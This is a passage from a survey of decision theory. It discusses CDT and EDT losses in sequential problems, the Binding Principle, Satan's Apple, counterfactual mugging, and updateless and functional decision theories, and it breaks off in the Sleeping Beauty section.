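Gallow nevertheless recommends that causal theorists accept these losses. An agent who can't bind her later selves is like a village whose herders ruin the common pasture because each does what is best given what the others will do. He calls the result an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. He also notes that followers of EDT lose money in other sequences, such as the one in which the agent pays not to look into the box. Someone who thinks rationality requires her to keep to a good plan can avoid both kinds of loss, whether she otherwise follows CDT or EDT. Gallow sees the question of whether rationality requires this as separate from the dispute between CDT and EDT.

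It is less clear whether the three boxes also violate Schwarz's principles. Gallow and Schwarz discussed the case below Schwarz's post, assuming a perfect predictor, which raises the advantage of switching to 40 dollars. Schwarz first answered that no plan is choosable, so no principle about choosable plans can fail. But suppose the agent may pick her first box at random, and the predictor can foresee the result. Then she should pay to switch if she learns which box she has, whichever it is, but keep her box if she doesn't learn this. Schwarz found this worrying and left it unresolved.

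### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who would profit from setting up a prediction puzzle. Their example responds to a sceptic who might say that predictors are rare and that nobody has a reason to set up such puzzles. In their Adversarial Offer, the buyer may buy one of two boxes for 1 dollar, or neither. The day before, the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

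Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25 per cent chance that it holds the money. A purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × 3 − 1, an average loss of 25 cents, and EDT says not to buy. CDT uses the buyer's probabilities before he takes his own choice into account. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second box and nothing. The first box is full unless she expected him to buy it, and likewise for the second, so

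$$P(\text{first full}) + P(\text{second full}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one of the boxes must therefore have at least a 50 per cent chance of being full. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The two-day version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale if he pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, but he knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box. He expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. A set of deals that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

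If he followed CDT and could choose a whole plan on Monday, he would never pay to call off the sale, because refusing both offers would leave him 20 cents better off whatever the boxes hold. Paying makes sense only because he can't rely on himself to refuse on Tuesday. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the payment doesn't depend on his using CDT on Monday.

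Oesterheld and Conitzer think this conflict is worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist can say that the advice changes because the agent has lost her influence over the prediction. Here the buyer already had no influence over the prediction on Monday, and the advice changes because he values the purchase differently. On Monday he expects to find 75 cents on average in whichever box he buys. On Tuesday he considers each box separately and finds one that seems to be worth at least $1.50. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces CDT's guaranteed losses to the same source, the idea that an agent has a special view of her own present acts that leaves out connections any observer can see.

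### How a causal theorist might reply

The seller can profit without predicting the buyer well, which answers the objection that no seller could predict him well enough. Suppose she is right only 55 per cent of the time and puts 2.10 dollars in the boxes instead of 3. Under CDT, one of them is still worth at least 5 cents more than its price, while she makes about 5 cents on each sale. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. And a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

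The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. At least one box is always full, so picking at random would earn him 50 cents or more on average. CDT permits the toss when he is indifferent between the boxes but never requires it, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically will keep losing money. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin then costs the buyer about a dollar, so no follower of CDT does it, and the original argument applies again.

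Somebody might instead dismiss such cases as irrelevant because they fall outside the conditions a decision theory is meant for. That is awkward for a causal theorist, because the case for CDT over EDT rests on Newcomb's problem, which is much the same kind of case. A better defence is that many theories recommend different things at different times, including EDT when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that EDT's followers can't object to inconsistency as such, but their own objections concern the Dutch book and the single sale, in which the buyer loses money on average although he makes only one decision.

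Other replies change CDT. Requiring ratifiable choices doesn't help, since buying either box and buying nothing are all unratifiable. The buyer could instead follow on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have fixed on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but the buyer still loses money in the single sale. It also makes the advice depend on irrelevant earlier choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the policy starts from her first decision, she should take one box if she was offered the peppermint and both if she wasn't. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a version of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way, which removes the conflict in a sequential problem by the philosopher Jack Spencer.

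A more promising change is to give the buyer a range of probabilities. Under some of them the first box is probably empty, and under others the second is. If he judges each purchase by the least favourable probability, he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, the cautious retailer who overturned her own plan used a similar rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems fair for a buyer who has precise probabilities and can't act unpredictably, but the offer doesn't show that every two-boxer must lose money.

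### Could anyone set up Newcomb Insurance?

In August 2026 Neal argued that Newcomb Insurance, unlike Newcomb's problem, couldn't happen without a fantastic predictor. An ordinary predictor could do fairly well in Newcomb's problem by sorting people into categories and noting how earlier members of each had chosen. But in Newcomb Insurance the agent won't bet that the predictor is right unless she believes, given everything she knows about her own deliberation, that it has a better than 75 per cent chance of being right.

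Neal considers a follower of CDT who tries to choose a whole plan and goes back and forth between the two that no other plan dominates. He imagines that she registers her choice on a display that shows "1" or "2", with a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes are left. After that she can't tell exactly when the time will run out, and whatever the display then shows is her choice. If $p$ is her probability that the predictor expected one box, "one box, bet wrong" is worth 75 dollars and "both boxes, bet wrong" is worth

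$$175p - 25(1 - p) = 200p - 25$$

When $p$ is above one half, she switches to "2". This makes her more likely to end up taking both boxes, so $p$ falls and she soon switches back. She keeps pressing the button, $p$ stays close to one half, and the display shows each number about half the time. Her final choice depends on accidents of timing, such as when she fidgeted or got distracted.

She has in effect tossed a coin, even though the rules may forbid it. A predictor that can't foresee the result will be right half the time, and nobody should risk 75 dollars to win 25 on those odds. Neal thinks even 80 per cent accuracy would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts.

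If the predictor does simulate her, Neal has her think she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation. Suppose she expects her counterpart to take one box and bet on "right". If she does the same, the real participant gets 125 dollars. If she instead takes both boxes and bets on "wrong", the real participant gets 175 dollars if she is that participant, but loses 75 if she is the simulation, because her choice makes the predictor expect both boxes. The average is 50, so she does better to take one box and bet on "right". Neal finds that this is the only ratifiable plan. She still wants to bet on "right" when the time comes, EDT gives the same advice, and no other plan would have been sure to pay more.

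The argument that nobody could set up the problem works best for an agent who chooses among whole plans. An agent who decides step by step doesn't waver, because leaning toward a choice gives her more reason to make it. Neal replies that many sensible people would think in terms of plans, and that a problem meant to test CDT can't leave them out. He also doubts that a careful person who decided step by step would let her first impression of the prediction determine her choice. He acknowledges a weakness in his own solution, which is that the simulation would have to be almost perfect, since a tiny error could change the result when somebody is wavering.

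Neal asks whether his argument also applies to the Adversarial Offer but leaves the question open. A buyer who wavered between the two boxes until his choice was effectively random would make money from the seller. But Neal's participants are human, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer may be a deterministic program. A seller with a copy of the program's code can run it first and see which box it buys, however long it switches between the boxes before choosing.

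## Whether the fault lies in the theory or in the inability to precommit

The buyer who paid 20 cents to cancel a sale would have kept his money if he could have committed himself in advance to refusing both offers. A defender of CDT can say that he lost it because he was unable to precommit, and that CDT gave him good advice at every step. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT in this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They call precommitment "binding", and in their main example an agent who lacks it suffers a much greater loss than the buyer does.

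### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so within two minutes he will have offered her all of them. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes only finitely many. In the original story, Eve cares first about staying and second about eating as much apple as possible. In Meacham's version, each piece is worth its size as a fraction of the apple, and expulsion is worth −10.

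Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece neither influences her other choices nor gives any evidence about them. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, refusing the first won't save her. If she is going to take only finitely many, accepting the first won't get her expelled. Either way, she is better off by 1/2 if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so CDT and EDT both tell her to take each one. She ends up with

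$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) - 10 = 1 - 10 = -9$$

She would have had 0 if she had refused everything, and almost 1 if she had taken the first hundred pieces and stopped.

If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could avoid this. When there is a best outfit, someone dressing for a party can safely reason about one garment at a time. If his green trousers go better than any others with whatever else he might wear, the best outfit must include them. But Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should just pick a large finite number of pieces, and that rationality doesn't require her to include a piece merely because she would do better with it whatever else she takes.

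That solution fails when she chooses one piece at a time. She can plan to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers the next one she will do better to take it, and nothing holds her to the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. None of the advisers has reasoned badly, although together they get her expelled.

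If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too, which under EDT would be a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reason. They say that rational people who can't bind themselves are sometimes punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Ulysses needed ropes because his preferences were going to change, but Eve needs something like ropes even though her preferences never change.

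Her precommitment would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose she resolves to refuse every piece but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one. Because there are infinitely many pieces, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham states the defence as a general rule, the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. As Elga pointed out to him, the rule needs a restriction. A theory might require people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. The absurd advice would apply only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the theory for that reason. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to theories whose advice depends only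 on the agent's present beliefs, utilities and options.

The principle also depends on what "binding" means, which could be having an extra option. For example, Satan might let Eve place a final order at the start, such as "the first hundred pieces and no more", after which she would have no further choices. In Meacham's formal version, every choice point in the decision tree gets an extra branch for each complete strategy, and that branch leads straight to the outcome the strategy would have produced.

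Binding could also mean having extra willpower. Eve would then face the same offers as before but would always carry out her plan, like a resolute chooser.

Willpower does not help someone who follows CDT at every step. If Eve plans to take every piece, sticking to her plan gets her expelled. If she plans to stop after a hundred, CDT will recommend taking the next piece when Satan offers it, so she can carry out her plan only by abandoning CDT. CDT's followers can therefore do badly even when they have willpower. The final order does help, because CDT recommends placing it for its excellent consequences, and afterwards Eve has nothing left to decide. So the defence works only if being able to bind oneself means having extra options like this one.

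Some psychological abilities may count as options in this sense. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. They think that if forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to win, he would be irrational not to form it. But forming an intention doesn't always make someone more likely to follow through. DiGiovanni points out that someone who resolves to go to the gym will probably go, because continuing is easier once he has started and he still wants to be fit. Someone who resolves to leave a visible thousand dollars behind will have no such help when she sees the money.

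### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. David Lewis replied in his 1981 paper *Why ain'cha rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to make clear that the choice doesn't cause the reward.

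*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) corrects looser versions of this reply. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, and whether that choice is irrational is the point in dispute.

Lewis wondered whether one-boxers had to accept his reply, and concluded with regret that they didn't. They would have to accept it if a predictor could also pre-reward choices that are irrational under EDT. Suppose an agent believes a predictor's announcement that it will leave the million only if it expects her to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends it. Likewise, if that choice is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by a thousand dollars, so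 EDT doesn't rank them equally. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so nobody could set up this problem.

A follower of EDT therefore can't expect to get rich by doing what her theory calls irrational, and she can treat predictable riches as a sign of a rational choice without contradicting herself. Lewis called the result a standoff.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. The clear box holds $10,000, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Erica proposes to judge a choice by how much someone would win on average if she made it repeatedly.

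| | Million there in 90 per cent of rounds | Million there in 10 per cent of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 910,000 | 110,000 |

Erica compares her average of 900,000 dollars with Chloe's 110,000. Chloe thinks the comparison is unfair, because the predictor puts much more money in front of Erica. If they both faced the same series of boxes, Chloe would win 10,000 dollars more per round, and this holds for any series. Erica answers that she creates her opportunities by deciding to take one box. Chloe replies that her choice in one round has no effect on later predictions, so the predictor could make them all before the first round begins.

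Meacham finds replies like Lewis's unsatisfying because they show only that two-boxers are consistent. Two-boxers would have a better reply if EDT also made its followers poor in some cases, because the taunt would then count against EDT too. The transparent boxes and the baseball bets seem to be such cases, but neither counts against EDT under the Binding Principle, because an EDT follower who could bind herself before she saw the money or heard the announcement would do so and get the better result.

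CDT can't be excused in this way if the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born. CDT then never recommends committing to one box, so she expects to leave with about a thousand dollars even if she can bind herself perfectly. The principle therefore deprives causal theorists of their best answer to the taunt, although three of them proposed the defence behind the principle. Arntzenius's position is especially awkward, because he later used the baseball bets to answer the taunt.

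A causal theorist might look for a matching case against EDT, in which the agent has known all her life what is in the boxes. If she knows that the opaque box is empty, she should take both according to EDT, whether or not she can bind herself. Meacham answers that the taunt works only against someone who expects in advance that people who choose differently will end up richer. This agent never expects that, because she has always known that one-boxing would get her nothing.

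Greene offers the causal theorist a better reply. Greene treats comparing decision theories like running an experiment on what happens to people who adopt them. If the prediction came before the agent was born, her theory had no effect on it, so the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her theory. A causal theorist can dismiss the case on these grounds, but only by accepting Greene's standard, which favours one-boxing whenever people's theories do influence the prediction.

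### Whether a theory would choose itself

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so we can ask which rule a theory would recommend for all the problems an agent is going to face. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, from a given agent's point of view, if what its followers do is among the strategies that the rule itself ranks highest. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of reflective consistency, but Meacham also specifies when a failure should count. The agent must believe three things about her future:

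1. She will revise her beliefs by conditionalisation.
2. Her utilities will stay the same.
3. She has only a negligible chance of deviating from the rule.

Without these conditions, a sensible rule could fail because the agent forgets things, changes her values or lacks self-control. Suppose she knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would now prefer a rule of always betting on heads to one that relied on her later beliefs. Someone who cares about other people's happiness, but expects to care only about money in future, would prefer a rule that kept her promoting happiness. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at his local bar would do best to go there and not drink, but if he expects to give in, then under EDT he should stay at home.

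EDT and CDT both fail even when the agent meets all three conditions. Before the agent sees the transparent boxes, EDT ranks always taking one box above following EDT. Before Satan makes his first offer, CDT ranks taking only the first hundred pieces above following CDT. If these agents could bind themselves, they would do as well as they could under any rule, so by the Binding Principle neither failure is the theory's fault.

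### Dithering between Damascus and Aleppo

In a story by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death keeps an appointment book that names a city for each of his victims. He writes it weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions. A man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die tomorrow only if he is in the city the book names for him. If he follows CDT and decides on Aleppo, he then expects Death to be there and would rather go to Damascus. If he decides on Damascus, he would rather go to Aleppo for the same reason.

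Gibbard and Harper thought the strangeness lay in the situation, not in CDT. The man's indecision also does him little harm, since he will end up in one city or the other anyway.

In Reed Richter's version, the man suffers for his indecision. He is in the desert, an hour's walk from either city, with five hours left before nightfall. He is tired, hungry and thirsty. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is a worse death than the one in the book. He decides on each step separately. If he follows CDT, he walks towards Aleppo until he starts to think that Death is waiting there, turns back towards Damascus until he starts to think the same about Damascus, and so on. When he has only just enough time left, he walks to the nearer city. This wastes four miserable hours, and he could foresee it all at the start.

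It is unclear whether the man's beliefs would change on the way. He can predict that he will turn round, which suggests that they wouldn't. But if they didn't change, he would have no reason to turn round and would walk straight to Aleppo, so they should have changed. Meacham avoids this puzzle by adding that after each step the man may stumble further in a random direction, so that a step towards Aleppo makes it more likely that he will end up there.

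If the man could bind himself, he would choose a city, walk straight there and spend the four hours in a tavern. The Binding Principle therefore implies that his wasted afternoon is no objection to CDT.

### A different problem

Causal theorists have also suggested that he toss a coin, and Meacham's case against the Binding Principle starts from this suggestion. An agent who can let a coin decide has a stable choice in the original story. Someone might therefore propose a Mixed Acts Principle, under which a result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't randomise.

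Meacham thinks this is plainly wrong. The coin gives the man options beyond his original two, and it must be a coin that Death can't predict, which raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. This is a different and much better situation, and CDT's good advice there doesn't excuse its advice in the original one. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody ignores a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

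Meacham makes the same point about binding. If Eve could bind herself by placing a final order, she would have options that she lacks in Satan's Apple. The claim that she would be all right if she could bind herself is therefore about a different problem.

He accepts a weaker principle, that no decision rule is to blame for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. He thinks this principle makes the stronger one look plausible. But some rules do avoid these results without binding. McClennen's resolute chooser can stop after a hundred pieces, and so can an agent who always does what she would have bound herself to do. Greene agrees with Meacham that adding options changes the problem.

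These objections defeat the Binding Principle as a general rule, but Arntzenius and colleagues could give it up and keep their argument about the advisers. That argument relies only on the claim that refusing a piece loses Eve some apple and doesn't keep her in the Garden, not on what she would do with more options. Meacham's own alternative, doing what she would have bound herself to do, still permits her to refuse a piece, because it compares whole strategies, and stopping early is far better than taking every piece. McClennen's rule even requires her to refuse if she had resolved to stop at that point. So the two sides still disagree about whether to judge each act by its results or by the rule that produces it. Greene suggests that anyone who cares only about what acts cause should admit that Eve's good choices ruin her. In Greene's view, Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability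 to bind herself because they too feel that a good theory shouldn't lead its followers to disaster.

DiGiovanni defends judging the act by returning to the traveller rescued from the desert. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had remarked that the traveller would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm in the city if he didn't pay the driver, and asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni imagines that the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets them in the city, where the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn five dollars. Her son is already safe, so it would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn the money. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position, and that any blame belongs to his earlier self, who failed to bind him. The comparison will persuade only those who already think of a person's successive selves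 as separate agents, because the driver predicted what the traveller would do, not what his mother would do.

### What a bound agent decides

Schwarz accepts Meacham's comparison between binding and randomising but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, so he has some sympathy for the idea that they also need to be able to bind themselves. He attributes this idea to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they say that being unable to bind oneself is no failure of rationality. If ideally rational agents do need this ability, Eve falls short of the ideal without making a bad choice, and CDT can still be the correct theory of how to choose.

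An ideal agent might not always want the ability to precommit. Schwarz himself found that an agent does better without it in the version of Newcomb Insurance with a coin. Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people should welcome this ability, but that is too strong if merely having it can cost them money.

Schwarz holds that someone who has bound herself to one-box makes no decision when she faces the boxes. On Meacham's alternative, she does not need to bind herself. She considers the boxes, sees that she would have bound herself to one-box, and deliberately leaves the thousand dollars behind.

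The two agents behave differently if they first hear of the problem after the predictor has filled the boxes. Unless Schwarz's agent had already bound herself in case such a problem came up, she has no plan to execute, so she decides for herself and takes both boxes. An agent who asks what she would have bound herself to do can still choose to take only one box.

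## Counterfactual mugging and theories that choose whole policies

An agent who does whatever she would have bound herself to do gives up 1,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem and usually gets a million. The same habit is harder to defend when it only costs her money. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a predictor called Omega that never lies and can work out what people would do in situations they never face. Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for 100 dollars. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her 10,000 dollars, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of this arrangement, and she will never meet Omega again.

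Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With some warning, she could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if she refused. She had no warning, so only her own way of deciding can make her pay. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, which stops her from consoling herself with the thought that half of her counterparts in parallel worlds saw heads and are now rich.

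Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability $R$, both for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't, the policy of paying has an expected value of $5{,}000R - 50$ and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $5{,}000(1 - R)$. Paying is better whenever $R$ is above 0.505.

One reader of Nesov's post offers an everyday version. A company sells 100-dollar tickets for a prize of 10,000 dollars, and only two are left, one of which must win. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one of them for you with his own money, and it loses. Several readers think you owe Bob 100 dollars, since the ticket was worth 5,000 dollars when he bought it. Others point out that Bob is a friend whose favours you may want again, and that nothing in the story makes your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him for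 a loss. If we add that condition and remove the friendship, the story has the same structure as the original problem with Omega.

### What CDT and EDT advise, and when

CDT and EDT both approve of paying at some point before the coin is known, and both advise refusing afterwards, but they change their advice at different times. abramdemski and JoshuaFox separate the stages by supposing that Omega scans the agent to make a copy, which it later consults. Let $q$ be her credence that the copy pays. The entries are expected values in dollars:

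| When she decides | CDT: pay | CDT: refuse | EDT: pay | EDT: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |
| After the scan, coin still unknown | 5,000$q$ − 50 | 5,000$q$ | 4,950 | 0 |
| After she learns of tails | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

CDT recommends paying until the scan is over, then recommends against it because the agent's choice can no longer affect the copy. EDT recommends paying until she learns how the coin landed. The figures for EDT assume that she treats her choice as near-conclusive evidence of the copy's, an assumption that abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe as questionable but usual in statements of the problem. So EDT fails the precommitment test here, as CDT does, although it passed in the standard Newcomb problem.

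Both theories can still recommend paying if the agent thinks she may be Omega's simulation, as in Newcomb's problem. If she cares about what the real person will receive, they recommend paying when the probability that she is the simulation is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. But Omega may be able to work out her answer without simulating anyone who could wonder whether she is a simulation. If Omega does run simulations, her decision may depend on how many, and it seems strange that she would need to know this before deciding whether to pay 100 dollars.

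### Deciding from the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying without relying on this doubt about who she is. Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai considers an AI that knows its own program, which takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns a decision. He proposes judging a decision by everything that follows if the program returns it for that input. This includes the behaviour of any other program that runs a copy of the AI's program, or runs a different program that always gives the same answers.

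Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code with a branch for each side of the coin. If the AI's answer is to pay, it loses $100 on the tails branch and gains $10,000 on the heads branch if Omega predicted that answer. The AI picks the answer with the best average payoff over both branches, so it pays if it thinks Omega predicts accurately enough. It never lowers the probability of heads, although its input includes the news that the coin landed tails.

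The difference from EDT is easy to see in a formula. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, $a$ an act, and $\pi$ her policy, so that $\pi(o)$ is what she does on observing $o$. EDT picks the act that maximises

$$E[U \mid A = a,\ O = o]$$

while Dai's original theory, now known as UDT 1.0, picks the act that maximises

$$E[U \mid \pi(o) = a]$$

with the expectation taken over the prior. EDT averages only over worlds in which she observes $o$. UDT also counts the worlds in which she never observes it but something depends on how she would have responded.

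She still responds to evidence, even though her prior stays fixed, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai gives the example of an AI that watches someone draw balls from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, it states a probability for red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. If it chooses the policy with the best average score over all possible orders, it will say 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as it would if it conditionalised. Choosing a policy and conditionalising can lead to different acts when what she would do after one observation affects her payoff after another.

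UDT 1.0 has a flaw, which Dai found and repaired in 2010. In an example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, the agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either 10 or 20 dollars. The experimenter simulates what she would have asked for if it had landed the other way, and pays her only if the two answers match. Asking for 20 however the coin lands is best. Suppose she sees heads, and her prior assigns probability $r$ to her asking for 20 on tails. If her choice on heads is no evidence about her choice on tails, asking for 20 has an expected value of $20r$ and asking for 10 has an expected value of $10(1 - r)$. She therefore asks for 10 if $r$ is below one third. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent who expects to ask for 10 will ask for 10.

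UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the answers together. It finds the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E[U \mid \pi]$$

and then performs $\pi^*(o)$. There are four policies in the example. Asking for 20 on both sides is worth 20 dollars, asking for 10 on both is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formal definitions of both versions. They agree about the mugging, because the agent has a decision to make on only one side of the coin.

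### Cohesive, timeless and functional decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar rule by asking what an agent would have bound herself to do. He starts with comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy $CS$ as

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\, iu(w_i)$$

The $w_i$ are possible worlds, and $ic$ and $iu$ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder, as in Meacham's formula for ordinary expected utility, so the rule has a causal and an evidential version. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needn't have made a plan or even thought about the problem before. What she has learned still matters, because Meacham counts her current credences as part of the problem.

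A person whose tastes have changed might object to serving her initial utilities. Meacham's second version replaces them with her current ones, $u$, and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been:

$$CoEU_2(CS) = \sum_i cr(ic_i) \sum_j ic_i(w_j : CS)\, u(w_j)$$

Here $cr$ is her current credence. Meacham admits that these rules also have odd results. Under them, the alcoholic who likes his local bar should go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if he will probably drink once he arrives.

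Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out. Because the predictor has also worked out that output, she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But she doesn't pay in the counterfactual mugging if she has already conditioned on tails, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the mugging among the problems that the theory couldn't solve.

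Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, keeps the idea of decisions as outputs of an abstract computation. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory* explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. A good predictor is like the second calculator because it computes what the agent will decide, whereas a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking computes nothing about the smoker's decision. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, while simple versions of EDT recommend taking one box and not smoking.

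The paper supports this with a precommitment argument. A follower of CDT would commit in advance to taking one box, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that wouldn't protect her from cancer. In both problems, FDT recommends at the time of choice what CDT would have recommended committing to in advance.

### Choosing a rule and ignoring what you see

MacDermott and colleagues use their causal graphs to identify two changes an agent needs to make to an ordinary decision theory before she will act as she would have committed herself to act. She has to evaluate her decision rule instead of her act, and she has to stop conditioning on her observations.

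Neither change alone would make a follower of CDT pay Omega. If she evaluates rules but conditions on tails, the rule "pay on tails" is worth −100 dollars, because she has already ruled out heads, the only case in which the rule earns money. If she ignores the result of the coin toss but evaluates acts, she is like the CDT agent after the scan, for whom paying costs 50 dollars on average and changes nothing else.

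MacDermott and colleagues combine this distinction with three ways of connecting a choice to its results. Evidential theories condition on the choice, causal theories intervene on it physically, and functional theories intervene on it as a logical fact.

| Theory | Evaluates | Uses observations | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
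| EDT | Acts | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Acts | Yes | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Acts | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Rules | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Rules | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Rules | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The three theories that ignore observations also recommend paying Omega. Updateless CDT still defects against a twin running the same program, because physically changing one twin's rule would not change the other's. Ignoring observations can't help here, since neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing.

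FDT gets the twins to cooperate by treating their shared rule as a single logical fact, but this requires working out what would happen if a function had a different output from the one it has. Nobody knows how to do that, even in principle, whereas an experiment can show what an ordinary intervention would do. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Dai also prefers conditioning, but with a probability distribution that covers uncertain logical facts. As published, FDT chooses an output only for the current observation, as UDT 1.0 does. MacDermott and colleagues simplify FDT by having it choose a whole rule.

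### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Deciding in advance can settle what to do even when people disagree about the probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 when she wakes.

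Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, supposes that each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. He asks what price she would want her later selves to accept, judging on Sunday. If she cares about the total they make, buying at $x$ pounds is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2(1 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

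and she wants them to buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If she treats the Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average, buying is worth

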